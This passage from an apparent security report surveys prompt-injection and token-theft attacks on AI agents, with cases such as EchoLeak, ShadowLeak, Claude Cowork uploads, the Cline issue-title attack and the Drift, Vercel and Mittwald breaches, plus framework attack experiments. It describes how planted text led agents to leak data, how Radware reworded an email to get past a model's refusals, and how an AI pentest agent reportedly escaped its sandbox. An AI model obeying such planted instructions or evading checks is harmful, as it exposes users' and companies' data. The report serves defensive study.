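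The remaining defence was that the browser would load images only from approved domains, which did not include the attacker's. But the approved list did include a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web pages to make previews. The image's address pointed to that service and contained the attacker's address, so the service passed the text on to the attacker. The employee had only asked a question and might have noticed a broken image.

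Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw.

Reddy and Gujral make the doubtful claim that EchoLeak was the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products.

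Reddy and Gujral also rate eight defences. They expect that a strict list of allowed image sources would stop the leak by itself, but that marking outside text in the model's input would not. They ran no experiments to test these predictions, and the list would have to exclude any service that will fetch an arbitrary address. They add that the attack would fail if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The support assistant could not follow that rule, because its job is to compare strangers' emails with customer records.

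### A link in a private channel

Chat platforms such as Slack often fetch a link as soon as someone posts it, to show a preview. An agent that can post a message can therefore trigger a request to any address, even if it has no web access of its own.

*Security Advisory*, on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes this flaw in a Slack MCP server that Anthropic had published as a reference example. In one demonstration, a user asked Claude Desktop to summarise a document and post the summary to their team. Instructions in the document made Claude read the latest message in one Slack channel, put it into a link and post the link in a private channel. Slack's preview program fetched the link, and the message appeared in Rehberger's web server log.

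An operator could restrict this MCP server to a single private channel. A user might then reasonably let the agent post without approval, assuming that only the channel's members would receive anything. The preview made that assumption false, even though Slack's access rules for the channel worked correctly.

The fix is to turn off previews in the two functions that post messages and replies, but Anthropic never made that change. Rehberger reported the flaw on May 27, 2025, and Anthropic archived the server two days later, possibly for unrelated reasons. People were still downloading it more than 14,000 times a week, so Rehberger estimated there could be tens of thousands of vulnerable installations. Download counts are a poor measure of installations, but every remaining user has to apply the fix or replace the server. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), a copy of the public record from Spain's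 cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 9.3, while Rehberger estimated 7.5. Neither the advisory nor the record describes an attack on a real user.

Data could leave the fictional company this way in two places. Its assistant posts to a chat channel shared with a partner firm, and the ticket system may also generate previews of links in comments.

### A request from the vendor's servers

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that gathers material for a report. The user had connected it to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and open a web page with those details in the URL. The agent did so when the user asked for research on that day's emails.

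OpenAI limited the addresses from which ChatGPT's answers could load images, which made a leak like EchoLeak's harder. Radware observed no comparable limit on the pages that Deep Research could open. Deep Research also sent the request from OpenAI's cloud, so neither the user's browser nor the employer's network equipment could block it.

At first, the model refused direct requests to send personal data. It also treated the attacker's address as suspicious and searched for it instead of opening it. Radware overcame this resistance by revising the email, guided partly by reasoning that the product displayed. In the final version, the agent encoded the data before sending it, supposedly for security, so a later check had only a meaningless string to examine. Radware reports a 100% success rate for this version but does not give the number of trials.

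Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it by early August without telling Radware how, and marked it resolved on September 3. Radware does not report any real attacks. It argues that the same method would work through other connectors, such as cloud drives and calendars, but demonstrated the attack only with Gmail.

For the fictional company, this outlet matters most at the billing agent, because the company cannot restrict or inspect the requests that the billing vendor's agent makes after receiving a customer's details. It can restrict outgoing traffic from its own assistant, which runs on a cloud account it controls.

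### An upload to the attacker's account

In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* reported a way to send data out without contacting a suspicious address. Claude can run code in an isolated environment, or sandbox. When network access was on, the default setting let the sandbox connect only to a short list of domains, mostly sources of software packages. The list also included Anthropic's API, which customers can use to upload files to their accounts.

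In Rehberger's demonstration, a document contained an API key for Rehberger's Anthropic account and instructions for Claude. Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it with that key, so the file arrived in Rehberger's account instead of the user's. One upload could hold up to 30 megabytes, far more than fits in a web address.

Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later it told Rehberger that such reports were in scope and that it had closed this one because of a process error. Rehberger had suggested fixing the problem by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

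The same route was open in January 2026, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days later by the security firm PromptArmor, describes a test in which a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and a file from the internet that was supposed to teach Claude how to analyse them. Hidden text in that file made Claude upload a loan estimate to the attacker's account. Cowork never asked the user for approval. The main test used Claude Haiku, a small model, but PromptArmor also got the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records in another test.

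This is the best-documented case of 2026 because the vendor later confirmed how it worked and published the fix. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the program checking Cowork's outgoing traffic let the upload through because it was going to an approved address. The rest of the sandbox had worked. Cowork's virtual machine now contains a proxy that intercepts calls to Anthropic's API and passes only those carrying the token issued for that session, so an attacker's key no longer works there. The check has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program.

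None of these accounts reports theft from a real user. But Anthropic warns that after such a leak, the log contains only a successful, authorised API call, so a lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none.

### Why a list of approved domains fails

An administrator who approves a domain usually has one use in mind, but the agent can then use every function the domain offers. If the domain serves the public, an attacker with an account there can use those functions too. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain is better understood as granting all of its functions than as naming a safe destination.

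This also changes the earlier count of twelve paths out of the fictional company, which treated each destination as one place. A service with a million customers can have a million places to store data, and some of its pages may be public.

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives several examples. The last column of the table covers what would happen if the proxy checked the account as well as the address.

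| Approved for | How an attacker could receive data there | Effect of checking the account |
|---|---|---|
| Calling Anthropic's API | Upload with the attacker's key | Stops it |
| Installing packages from npm, a public software library | A package that the attacker can read | Stops uploads with the attacker's credentials, but not a public package published from the user's account |
| Fetching code from GitHub | A public repository or snippet | The same |
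| Reading the company's Google documents | A Google form that belongs to the attacker | Little, since a form can accept answers without a login |
| Reaching one storage area at Amazon or Microsoft, by approving the whole cloud domain | Storage or a machine that the attacker rents there | Approving only the exact address already stops it |

An account check works when the attacker has to supply a credential and the proxy can recognise the right one. It would not have stopped the GitHub attack demonstrated by Invariant Labs, in which the agent used the victim's own account to publish private data. To stop that, the proxy would also have to check the operation, for example by allowing downloads from GitHub but not uploads. The EchoLeak relay needs a different limit, because the Teams service made the request and the attacker didn't need an account.

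A proxy that checks accounts or operations must also read the contents of each request. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the company has to let the proxy decrypt it. The proxy then holds sensitive data and becomes a target itself.

A domain can also change owners after someone approves it. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes ForcedLeak, a 2025 flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce. An outsider could put instructions into a public sales enquiry form, and the agent followed them when an employee later asked about that enquiry. One domain on Salesforce's approved list had expired, and anyone could buy it for $5. An account check would not stop this, since the attacker owns the whole domain. Someone has to review the list and remove domains that the organisation no longer controls.

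### An answer in a shared channel

Data can also reach the wrong people without any request to an outside address. The ServiceNow agents leaked a confidential ticket to a low-privileged user while following a planted instruction, but a question asked without malicious intent can cause the same kind of leak.

The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a chief financial officer (CFO) whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent acts with the CFO's permissions, which cover salary data that some members of the channel are not allowed to see. Kolhe adds a junior analyst who asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent retrieves the budget and the executives' salaries, and everyone in the channel can read the answer. The example is hypothetical, and neither source documents a real incident of exactly this kind.

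OAuth has no rule for an answer that several people will read. The agent would need to use only the permissions that all of them share. If the CFO and a payroll manager may read both budgets and salaries, but the analyst may read only budgets, the shared set is:

{budgets, salaries} ∩ {budgets, salaries} ∩ {budgets} = {budgets}

The choice of whose rights to check matters as much as the moment of the check.

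| Check | What happens to the salary file |
|---|---|
| The CFO's rights, at retrieval | The agent reads it and may reveal it to the analyst |
| The rights of whoever asks, at retrieval | The analyst's question can't reach it, but the CFO's own question in the channel can |
| Every viewer's rights, at retrieval | The model never receives it |
| Every viewer's rights, at output | The model receives it, and a filter has to detect salary information in the finished answer |

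Kolhe, who works at Okta, recommends checking every viewer's rights when the agent retrieves data. The agent would then get a token that cannot open the salary file. Okta sells such authorization products, but the argument against relying on an output filter holds regardless. A file's access rules don't carry over to a sentence the model writes from it, and a filter may recognise a salary figure but miss a remark that one executive earns twice as much as another.

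Getting the list of permissions right is harder. The chat platform stores the channel's membership, while another platform stores the salary file's access rules and may list the same people under different identifiers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* notes that there is no standard way to find the overlap in the members' permissions, and that existing fine-grained access controls could help but are complicated to implement.

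### Remembered conversations

An agent's long-term memory poses the same problem, because it may hold facts from many conversations with different people. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule for this. Each remembered item carries a list of the people present when the agent recorded it, which Liu calls its audience (unrelated to a token's audience). If *V* is the set of people who can read the current conversation and *A* is the item's list, the agent may give the item to the model only if

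*V* ⊆ *A*

Suppose the CFO discussed a bonus with the payroll manager in private, and a budget in a channel that also included an analyst. In a later chat with the analyst alone, the agent may use the budget but not the bonus, because the CFO and the analyst were both present only for the budget discussion. If the system can't establish who is reading, it uses only public items.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) extends the rule to summaries. A summary that mixes the bonus and the budget is available only to people who were present for both. In tests on 10,000 artificial conversation histories, no forbidden item appeared in any of 200,000 inputs to the model. Ordinary retrieval, which selects items by relevance alone, exposed forbidden items in 82% of its inputs.

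The rule excludes forbidden items by definition, so the zero mainly confirms that the software applied it. The effect on useful memories is more informative. In their top five results, the restricted systems returned on average 30 percentage points more of what the viewers were entitled to see than ordinary retrieval did, because forbidden items had been taking up places in the ordinary results.

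The rule assumes that the messaging platforms identify everyone correctly and that nothing enters the model's input without being checked. It can also block too much. In a channel with one member of the partner firm, the fictional company's assistant could use almost nothing it had learned internally, though it could send the full answer privately to an employee who asked.

The system must still check output when the destination changes after retrieval. The agent might read the salary file in a private conversation with the CFO, where the check on viewers passes, and then post a summary to the channel. Liu's rule controls only what the model reads, so other safeguards must authorize actions like this post.

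For the same reason, checking the viewers' rights would not have stopped EchoLeak. Kolhe lists it among the failures that share this cause, but the only intended viewer was the employee, who was entitled to everything Copilot retrieved. The attacker received the data through the image, so the defence had to control which addresses could receive requests from links or images in the answer.

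## What happened in the known breaches?

Most of the attacks on agents described so far were researchers' demonstrations, but attackers have also stolen from real companies through AI products and their connectors. The companies involved have published accounts of three such breaches: Salesloft Drift in 2025, and Vercel and Mittwald in 2026. In all three, the attackers stole tokens and did not need to deceive a model.

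### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Salesloft sells software to sales teams. Its product Drift is an AI chat agent that companies connect to other systems, usually including Salesforce, to track their dealings with customers. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, described the thefts for Google's threat intelligence group. In September, Salesloft published findings by Mandiant, an incident response firm that Google owns, which The Record and The Hacker News (2025) summarised. The two accounts give this sequence:

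1. From March to June 2025, the attacker had access to a Salesloft GitHub account, downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows.
2. During those months, the attacker also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems.
3. The attacker then got into Drift's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.
4. Between August 8 and August 18, the attacker used these tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts.
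5. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

The theft did not involve Drift's language model. The tokens were genuine, so Salesforce handled the attacker's requests as if they came from Drift. Google found that the problem did not come from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The attacker deleted the query jobs afterwards, but the logs remained. To find out what it had lost, a company had to look for unusual activity under the account that Drift used.

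The attacker first counted the records of each type, then retrieved details of users and support cases, with up to 10,000 cases in one query. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues concluded that credentials were the main target. The damage could therefore reach systems that had no connection to Drift, for example if someone had typed a password into a support case.

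Salesloft initially underestimated the damage, indicating that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

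Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. The 22 are a minimum, since other companies may have lost data without announcing it, and the 700 include organisations that may have lost nothing.

The tokens were revoked 12 days after the first known theft from a customer, but about five months after the attacker first got into the GitHub account. When Salesloft published Mandiant's findings, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub or AWS, or why the tokens were in the AWS environment.

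### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

Vercel runs a cloud platform where developers host web applications. It had no contract with Context.ai, a small AI company, but one of its employees had used a work account to sign up for a Context.ai product.

That product, released in June 2025, used AI agents to build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in other applications through another company's service. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the Vercel employee granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings appear to have allowed such broad access to the company's Google Workspace.

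The breach started at Context.ai. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces it to about February, when malware called Lumma Stealer infected an employee's computer, reportedly after the employee downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. Context.ai's April 19 statement doesn't mention the malware, so the account of the infection comes from outside investigators, chiefly the security firm Hudson Rock.

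The two companies' bulletins confirm the rest of the path. The attacker entered Context.ai's AWS account in March and probably took users' OAuth tokens there. The attacker used one of those tokens to take over the employee's Google Workspace account and then the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker moved through Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables. These settings, which a hosted program needs to run, often include database passwords and API keys.

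How the attacker got from the Google account into the Vercel account is not public. The attacker could plausibly have used mail, stored documents or single sign-on, and the access the employee granted may have opened more than one of these routes.

Vercel let developers mark a variable as sensitive so that no one could read it after it was saved. Developers had to mark each variable individually, and the attacker read only the unmarked ones. Trend Micro describes the unmarked variables as unencrypted, but it also quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, saying that Vercel encrypts all of them in storage. Vercel (2026) also wrote that the attacker decrypted them. The problem was probably that an internal account could have the values decrypted, which encryption in storage does not prevent.

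### Who noticed, and when

Context.ai detected the intrusion into its AWS account in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut down the environment. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken OAuth tokens. The shutdown had not protected the Vercel employee, because the attacker already had a copy of the employee's token and Google still accepted it.

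Vercel disclosed the breach on April 19 but hasn't published the date on which it first noticed the attacker. One customer reported that OpenAI alerted them on April 10 to a leaked API key, which the customer said existed only at Vercel. If that is right, at least one stolen credential was exposed nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach. This is a single report, and it doesn't show that Vercel knew of the breach by then.

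Vercel first said that a "limited subset" of customers was affected, then found a small number of additional accounts, and has never given a total. It also found some customer accounts with signs of compromise that appeared unrelated to this incident. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security firm Socket confirmed that the attacker had not altered the software packages Vercel publishes. Vercel closed the incident on October 16.

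In their bulletins, Vercel traces the incident to Context.ai, while Context.ai points to Vercel's settings. Without the intrusion at Context.ai there would have been no stolen token, and narrower permissions would have made the token less useful. Vercel also warned that the compromise of Context.ai's Google application potentially affected hundreds of users in many organisations, so other companies may have been exposed in the same way.

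Someone on the criminal forum BreachForums claimed to have much more, including about 580 employee records, source code, and tokens for GitHub and npm. The seller claimed a link to the hacking group ShinyHunters and allegedly demanded $2 million. Known members of the group denied involvement, and Trend Micro treats the claims as unverified. The confirmed attack path does not require such extensive access.

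### Mittwald, October and November 2026

Mittwald is a German web host whose customers are mostly web agencies. Its MCP server let customers connect AI assistants to mStudio, the company's control panel for websites and hosting. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) and *Mittwald* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarise a timeline that the managing director, Robert Meyer, published on November 7.

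| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 21 | The attacker first tests a flaw in the MCP server, while much of the industry is busy with an urgent flaw in the programming language PHP |
| From October 23 | The attacker behaves like an ordinary customer, registers test accounts and tries simple injection attacks on the platform |
| October 27 | The attacker registers another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
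| November 4 | Mittwald notices unusual behavior, locks the first account and switches off the MCP server |
| November 5 | Mittwald blocks projects with traces of the attack and disables mStudio logins and remote access |
| November 6 | Investigators finish examining 56 compromised projects, and further scans find no others |
| November 7 | mStudio and remote access return |

The attacker used the flaw to read the session tokens of customers who had used the MCP server. A session token proves that someone has already logged in, so the attacker needed no password or second factor. Each token gave access to mStudio with all of that customer's rights. If an agency had connected an assistant to help with one client's website, the agency's token would also have given access to its other clients' projects.

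Mittwald revoked all tokens and blocked API keys as a precaution. It also began offering passkeys, which make logins harder to steal but would not have stopped someone who already had a session token. As in the Salesloft and Vercel breaches, one stolen credential could lead to others, so Mittwald told customers who had used the server after October 27 to also replace the credentials stored in their projects, including those for databases, mail accounts and other companies' APIs.

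Mittwald has found no sign that anyone published customer data. It is telling affected customers privately whether the attacker retrieved files, databases or mailboxes, so the public knows that 56 projects were broken into but little about how much data the attacker took.

The flaw remains undisclosed. According to *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026), it is unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in an open-source MCP library. The attacker's first test came one day after the MCP project published its October advisories for the TypeScript SDK. The timing may be a coincidence, as no public evidence connects the two events or shows that Mittwald used this SDK.

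A second attack followed on the night before November 12, this time through a flaw in Mittwald's company website. Mittwald took the site offline and again disabled the customer centre, mStudio and remote access. It said the attackers had not taken over or defaced the site, and that it had found no sign that they had accessed internal systems. Customers' websites and mailboxes kept running, and the other services were back by the afternoon of November 13.

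Cornelißen attributes both attacks to the same people, based on Mittwald's status page, but Mittwald's reasons for this are not public. Meyer had promised a detailed report for the week of November 9. By November 13, the report had not appeared and the MCP server was still offline.

### Did the attackers use AI?

Meyer believes the Mittwald attacker used AI tools, because in some cases only seconds passed between steps that would take a person much longer. An ordinary script can also act within seconds. When Martin asked Mittwald how it had distinguished AI tools from a script, the company didn't immediately reply, and it has offered no other evidence.

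Vercel's chief executive, Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had accelerated the attack, because the attackers moved fast and understood Vercel well. Vercel's bulletin mentions the attackers' speed and knowledge of the company but not AI.

The Drift thefts are a reason to be cautious about treating an attack's speed as evidence of AI. Google found that the programs querying Salesforce included standard Python libraries and one that identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". Conventional automation of this kind can export data from one organisation after another, and Google didn't attribute any of the activity to AI.

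Trend Micro suggests looking for better evidence, such as how an intruder recovers from errors. A fixed script tends to repeat a failed request or stop, whereas a language model can read the error message and try something else. Logs of failed requests at Mittwald or Vercel might therefore be better evidence of whether the intruder used a language model than the intervals between successful requests.

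More evidence supports AI's role in a breach at WorkOS, a developer software company. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that an intruder first reached the API of an internal sales tool on October 25 and retrieved customer records in bulk on October 30. WorkOS noticed the unusual volume of queries that day and removed public access to the tool. A security researcher then came forward and said the intruder was an AI agent. The researcher had been running tests with ARTEX, a framework for AI-driven penetration testing, when the agent left its isolated environment.

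In that case, the explanation came from the researcher who ran the agent. This is stronger evidence than a log showing rapid activity, although the researcher had an interest in presenting the breach as an accident. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes another case, in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. Spain's data protection agency was investigating it in September.

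Whether AI helped an attacker is also a separate question from whether the victim's own agents were secure. The WorkOS intruder got in through an exposed internal tool, which an attacker could have exploited without AI.

### Cline, February 2026

In at least one real attack, an attacker appears to have used planted text to get from one platform to another. The target was Cline, an AI programming tool. Its developers used an AI bot to sort issues filed in Cline's public GitHub repository, and the bot's workflow put each issue's title into the model's input.

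The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an issue title could therefore contain instructions for the bot. As Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains, the path from there to Cline's users combined several known weaknesses:

1. An outsider files an issue with instructions in its title.
2. The bot reads the title and follows them.
3. The attacker uses the bot's access to tamper with a cache, a store of files that GitHub's automated jobs reuse.
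4. A more privileged job that publishes Cline's software loads the altered files, which gives the attacker its publishing credentials.
5. The attacker publishes a new version of Cline on npm, and developers install it.

On February 17, someone used a stolen npm token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline published a corrected version and revoked the token within about eight hours.

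Cline stressed that no malicious code had reached its users. That is true of the package, but developers received an agent they had not asked for. The agent had full access to their systems, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, a post by the security company grith.ai that LWN quotes. The post's title overstates what is known, because the altered version was downloaded about 4,000 times and automated systems may account for some of those downloads.

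Cline confirmed the stolen token and the altered package. The evidence for the planted instruction's role comes more from outside analysis, and is circumstantial but good. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists test issues that an account called "glthub-actions", with an "l" in place of the "i", had opened and closed by January 31. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan says the published tests took place on a copy of the repository, which suggests that someone else opened these issues.

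Khan's last email to Cline, on February 7, went unanswered, and Khan published the flaw on February 9. The maintainers fixed it about 30 minutes later and deleted the vulnerable workflows. The unauthorised version appeared eight days later, on February 17. The attacker therefore either took the token before the fix or got it some other way. In either case, the token still worked on February 17 because the fix had not cancelled it.

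### How the breaches compare

| | Salesloft Drift | Vercel and Context.ai | Mittwald | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A Salesloft GitHub account, by unknown means | Context.ai, reportedly through malware | A flaw in the MCP server | Probably the title of a GitHub issue |
| Credential taken | OAuth tokens of Drift's customers | An employee's Google token, then customers' keys | Customers' session tokens | A token for publishing on npm |
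| Platforms crossed | GitHub, AWS, Salesforce, Google Workspace | AWS, Google Workspace, Vercel | MCP server, mStudio, customer projects | GitHub, npm, developers' machines |
| Delay | 12 days from the first known customer theft to revocation | About three to seven weeks from the token's first use to disclosure | 8 days from the exploit to detection | 8 hours from publication to correction |
| Known extent | 22 companies confirmed by September 2025, more than 700 possible | An undisclosed number of customers | 56 projects | About 4,000 downloads |

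The delays can't be used to rank the companies because they measure different things. Cline's eight hours cover only the part of the attack that anyone with access to npm could see.

Even in the Cline case, the attacker needed a stolen token to reach users. If the outside analysis is right, the attacker got that token through prompt injection. Prompt injection and token theft can therefore be stages of the same attack, and a record that names only the stolen credential may leave out the prompt injection that exposed it.

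AI products also played a part in the Salesloft and Vercel breaches, though their models did not fail. Drift and Context.ai's office product were useful because they could act in other systems, which required them to hold their customers' tokens. Any other software holding the same tokens would have been as valuable to the attacker. But companies that adopt agents tend to create more of these collections of tokens, often at young firms that their own security staff have never examined.

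### Why stolen tokens dominate the record

Attackers may prefer stolen tokens because the results are predictable. The attacker chooses the query, and Salesforce returns the matching records every time the query is valid. With prompt injection, the attacker has to wait for someone's agent to read the text, the model may not act on it, and the agent may not have access to anything useful.

One intrusion can also yield many tokens. The tokens taken from Drift may have given the attacker access to more than 700 organisations. If the attacker had instead emailed planted instructions to 700 companies, with a hypothetical success rate of 1%, they would have expected to get into about seven. Planted text would need a very high success rate to get an attacker into as many organisations as a central store of valid credentials can.

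This argument is weaker when a single agent holds a credential that many others depend on. Cline's bot held such a credential, so one successful attack could reach everyone who updated the software. Attackers' preferences may also be changing. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for planting instructions where AI agents would read them, though this is not yet evidence of losses.

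Some losses from prompt injection may also go undetected. The attackers at Salesloft's customers left many traces. They exported large volumes of data using unfamiliar programs, often through Tor, a network that hides a user's address. WorkOS caught its intruder because of the volume of queries. But an agent that follows a planted instruction uses its usual account from its usual address, and it may need to send only one record. The log then contains an ordinary authorised call, as Anthropic warned about uploads from Cowork.

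Context.ai's experience suggests how much an investigation can miss. The company knew about the intrusion and had a leading forensic firm investigating, but did not recognise that tokens had been taken until another victim came forward. An organisation with no sign of an intrusion is even less likely to search months of email for the sentence that made an assistant act. Cline is an exception partly because both ends of the attack were public, the issues on GitHub and the altered package on npm.

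Companies publish only what they choose to or have to, which skews the record further. Salesloft, Vercel and Mittwald needed customers to replace credentials and could hardly ask them to without announcing a breach. When a vendor fixes an injection flaw on its own servers, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, customers may not need to do anything. Disclosure duties also differ, and a victim that reports data theft may not have to say whether the attacker deceived a model. Official lists of exploited flaws, such as CISA's, which includes the LiteLLM flaw, can also leave this out.

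Researchers publish prompt injection attacks because the technique is new and publicity helps their firms. They rarely break into a vendor's cloud account to show that stolen tokens work. As a result, the public evidence on prompt injection comes mostly from researchers' tests, and the evidence on token theft comes mostly from companies that suffered it.

Token theft caused the largest confirmed losses, probably in large part because of its greater reach. That doesn't explain why so few injection attacks have been confirmed, since planting text takes almost no effort and products were still vulnerable to it in 2026. Either most attackers had not yet tried it, or some succeeded without anyone tracing the loss back to a model. The few published breaches aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. To find out, companies would need logs that link each action an agent takes to the text the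 model had read before it.

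## How common are these weaknesses in deployed systems?

The published breaches are too few to show how many other systems have the same weaknesses. Researchers have tried to find out by attacking test applications, scanning the internet, reading published code and setting up decoy servers.

### Four frameworks under the same attacks

In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) attacked applications they had built with LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. Their twelve experiments covered seven boundaries: three separate the agent's model from the user, outside content and tools, and four separate the agent from its files, execution environment, memory and other agents. They counted an attack as successful only if it had an unauthorised effect, such as opening a protected file. The table shows eight of the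 experiments.

| Attack | LangChain | LangGraph | AutoGen | OpenClaw | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of permitted tools that reads a secret file | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Nothing |
| Encoded instruction passed to a privileged component | Partly succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Nothing |
| Hostile command passed from planner to executor | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | A filter at the point of execution |
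| Forged delegation between agents | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | In a second version, a check on who may delegate |
| False claim of a reviewer's identity | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | In a second version, a separate approval record |
| Injected shell commands | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | An approval step in LangChain; elsewhere the model didn't comply |
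| File path that leads outside the permitted folder | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | A path check, or a sandbox in OpenClaw |
| Link redirected after the path check | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Nothing |

In the tool-chaining experiment, the agent's authorised task was to summarise a report. The attacker instructed it to read a secret file, encode the contents and write them into an output report. The agent had tools for all three steps, and nothing checked whether its use of them fit the task. All four applications read the secret, though they differed in how much of the rest they completed.

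The encoded instruction shows how a component without privileges can still cause a privileged action. A decoder with no access to files turned the attacker's text into plain language. The application automatically passed the result to an executor that could create files, and the executor followed the decoded instruction. The LangChain attempt counts as a partial rather than a full success only because a decoding error changed the new file's name.

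The planner also had no privileges of its own. It read a maintenance request and wrote an instruction for an executor with a simulated shell. When the request asked for a reverse shell, a connection that gives an outsider control of the machine, the command reached the executor in all four applications, where a filter recognised and blocked it. Nothing checked the command at the handoff, so a harmful command that the filter didn't recognise might have run.

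In the forged delegation, a project summary contained a request to read a protected file and a claim of administrative authority. One agent turned this into a structured handoff, and a second agent with access to the file read it and put the secret in its report. In the protected version, the application checked whether the first agent had the right to delegate that action, removed the request from the handoff and withheld the file-reading tool, so the secret stayed private.

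The identity attack was simpler. An attacker's message claimed that a trusted reviewer had approved an action, and the executor accepted the claim. The protected version required a record from the actual reviewer that named the approved action, the file and the request. A coordinator checked those fields before anything ran.

Lazer and colleagues wrote some of these checks themselves, so the results describe their applications rather than guarantees that come with each framework. This makes the results a poor basis for choosing between the four frameworks.

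### An old model and missing checks

Lazer and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in all their runs. In Mellafe Zuvic's separate test of 27 models, gpt-4o-mini attempted the unauthorised action in every trial, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The obedience Lazer and colleagues observed is therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would follow the same text.

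In the prompt injection experiments, even gpt-4o-mini resisted a plain order to ignore earlier instructions, a fake new task and a claim to speak for the developer. But it called the forbidden tool in three of the four frameworks when the text presented the secret file as necessary for a complete summary, although none of the final answers contained the secret. Mellafe Zuvic also found that wording mattered. GLM-4.7 attempted the unauthorised action in 28% of trials with a crude instruction and in 100% when the instruction made the action look like part of the user's task.

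The missing permission checks do carry over to applications that use newer models. The redirected link is the clearest case, because the model didn't have to follow an attacker's instructions. It requested a report it was allowed to read, the application approved the path, and the attacker then pointed the link at a private file before the application opened it. A better model would make the same request, and the application would still open the private file.

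The frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited don't check by default whether the values in a call are acceptable, but they do make simpler checks. LangChain and LlamaIndex confirm that the requested tool exists, and may check that its arguments have the right form, before they run it. Checking the form can't distinguish an attacker's account number from a customer's, because both have the same form. Stripe's toolkit passes on the amount, customer and payment reference that the model supplies, although Stripe's remote MCP service, which the audit didn't cover, may have further checks.

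The list of approved accounts that stopped the payout change in Mellafe Zuvic's test is part of a control called ScopeGate. ScopeGate blocks any action that doesn't use a listed tool, approved values and an amount below a ceiling. Some actions also require a key that prevents repeats.

An early version of the control refused any amount above the ceiling but accepted a special value that means "not a number", because a computer doesn't treat that value as greater than anything. The corrected version refused all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal. It also allowed ten legitimate calls. Mellafe Zuvic designed both the control and the tests, so other attackers may find other flaws.

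The audit can't show how many companies have added such a check, because that requires evidence from published or deployed software.

### Servers on the public internet

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) are based on searches of the internet for live MCP servers. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) and *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) are based on examinations of published server code.

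| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
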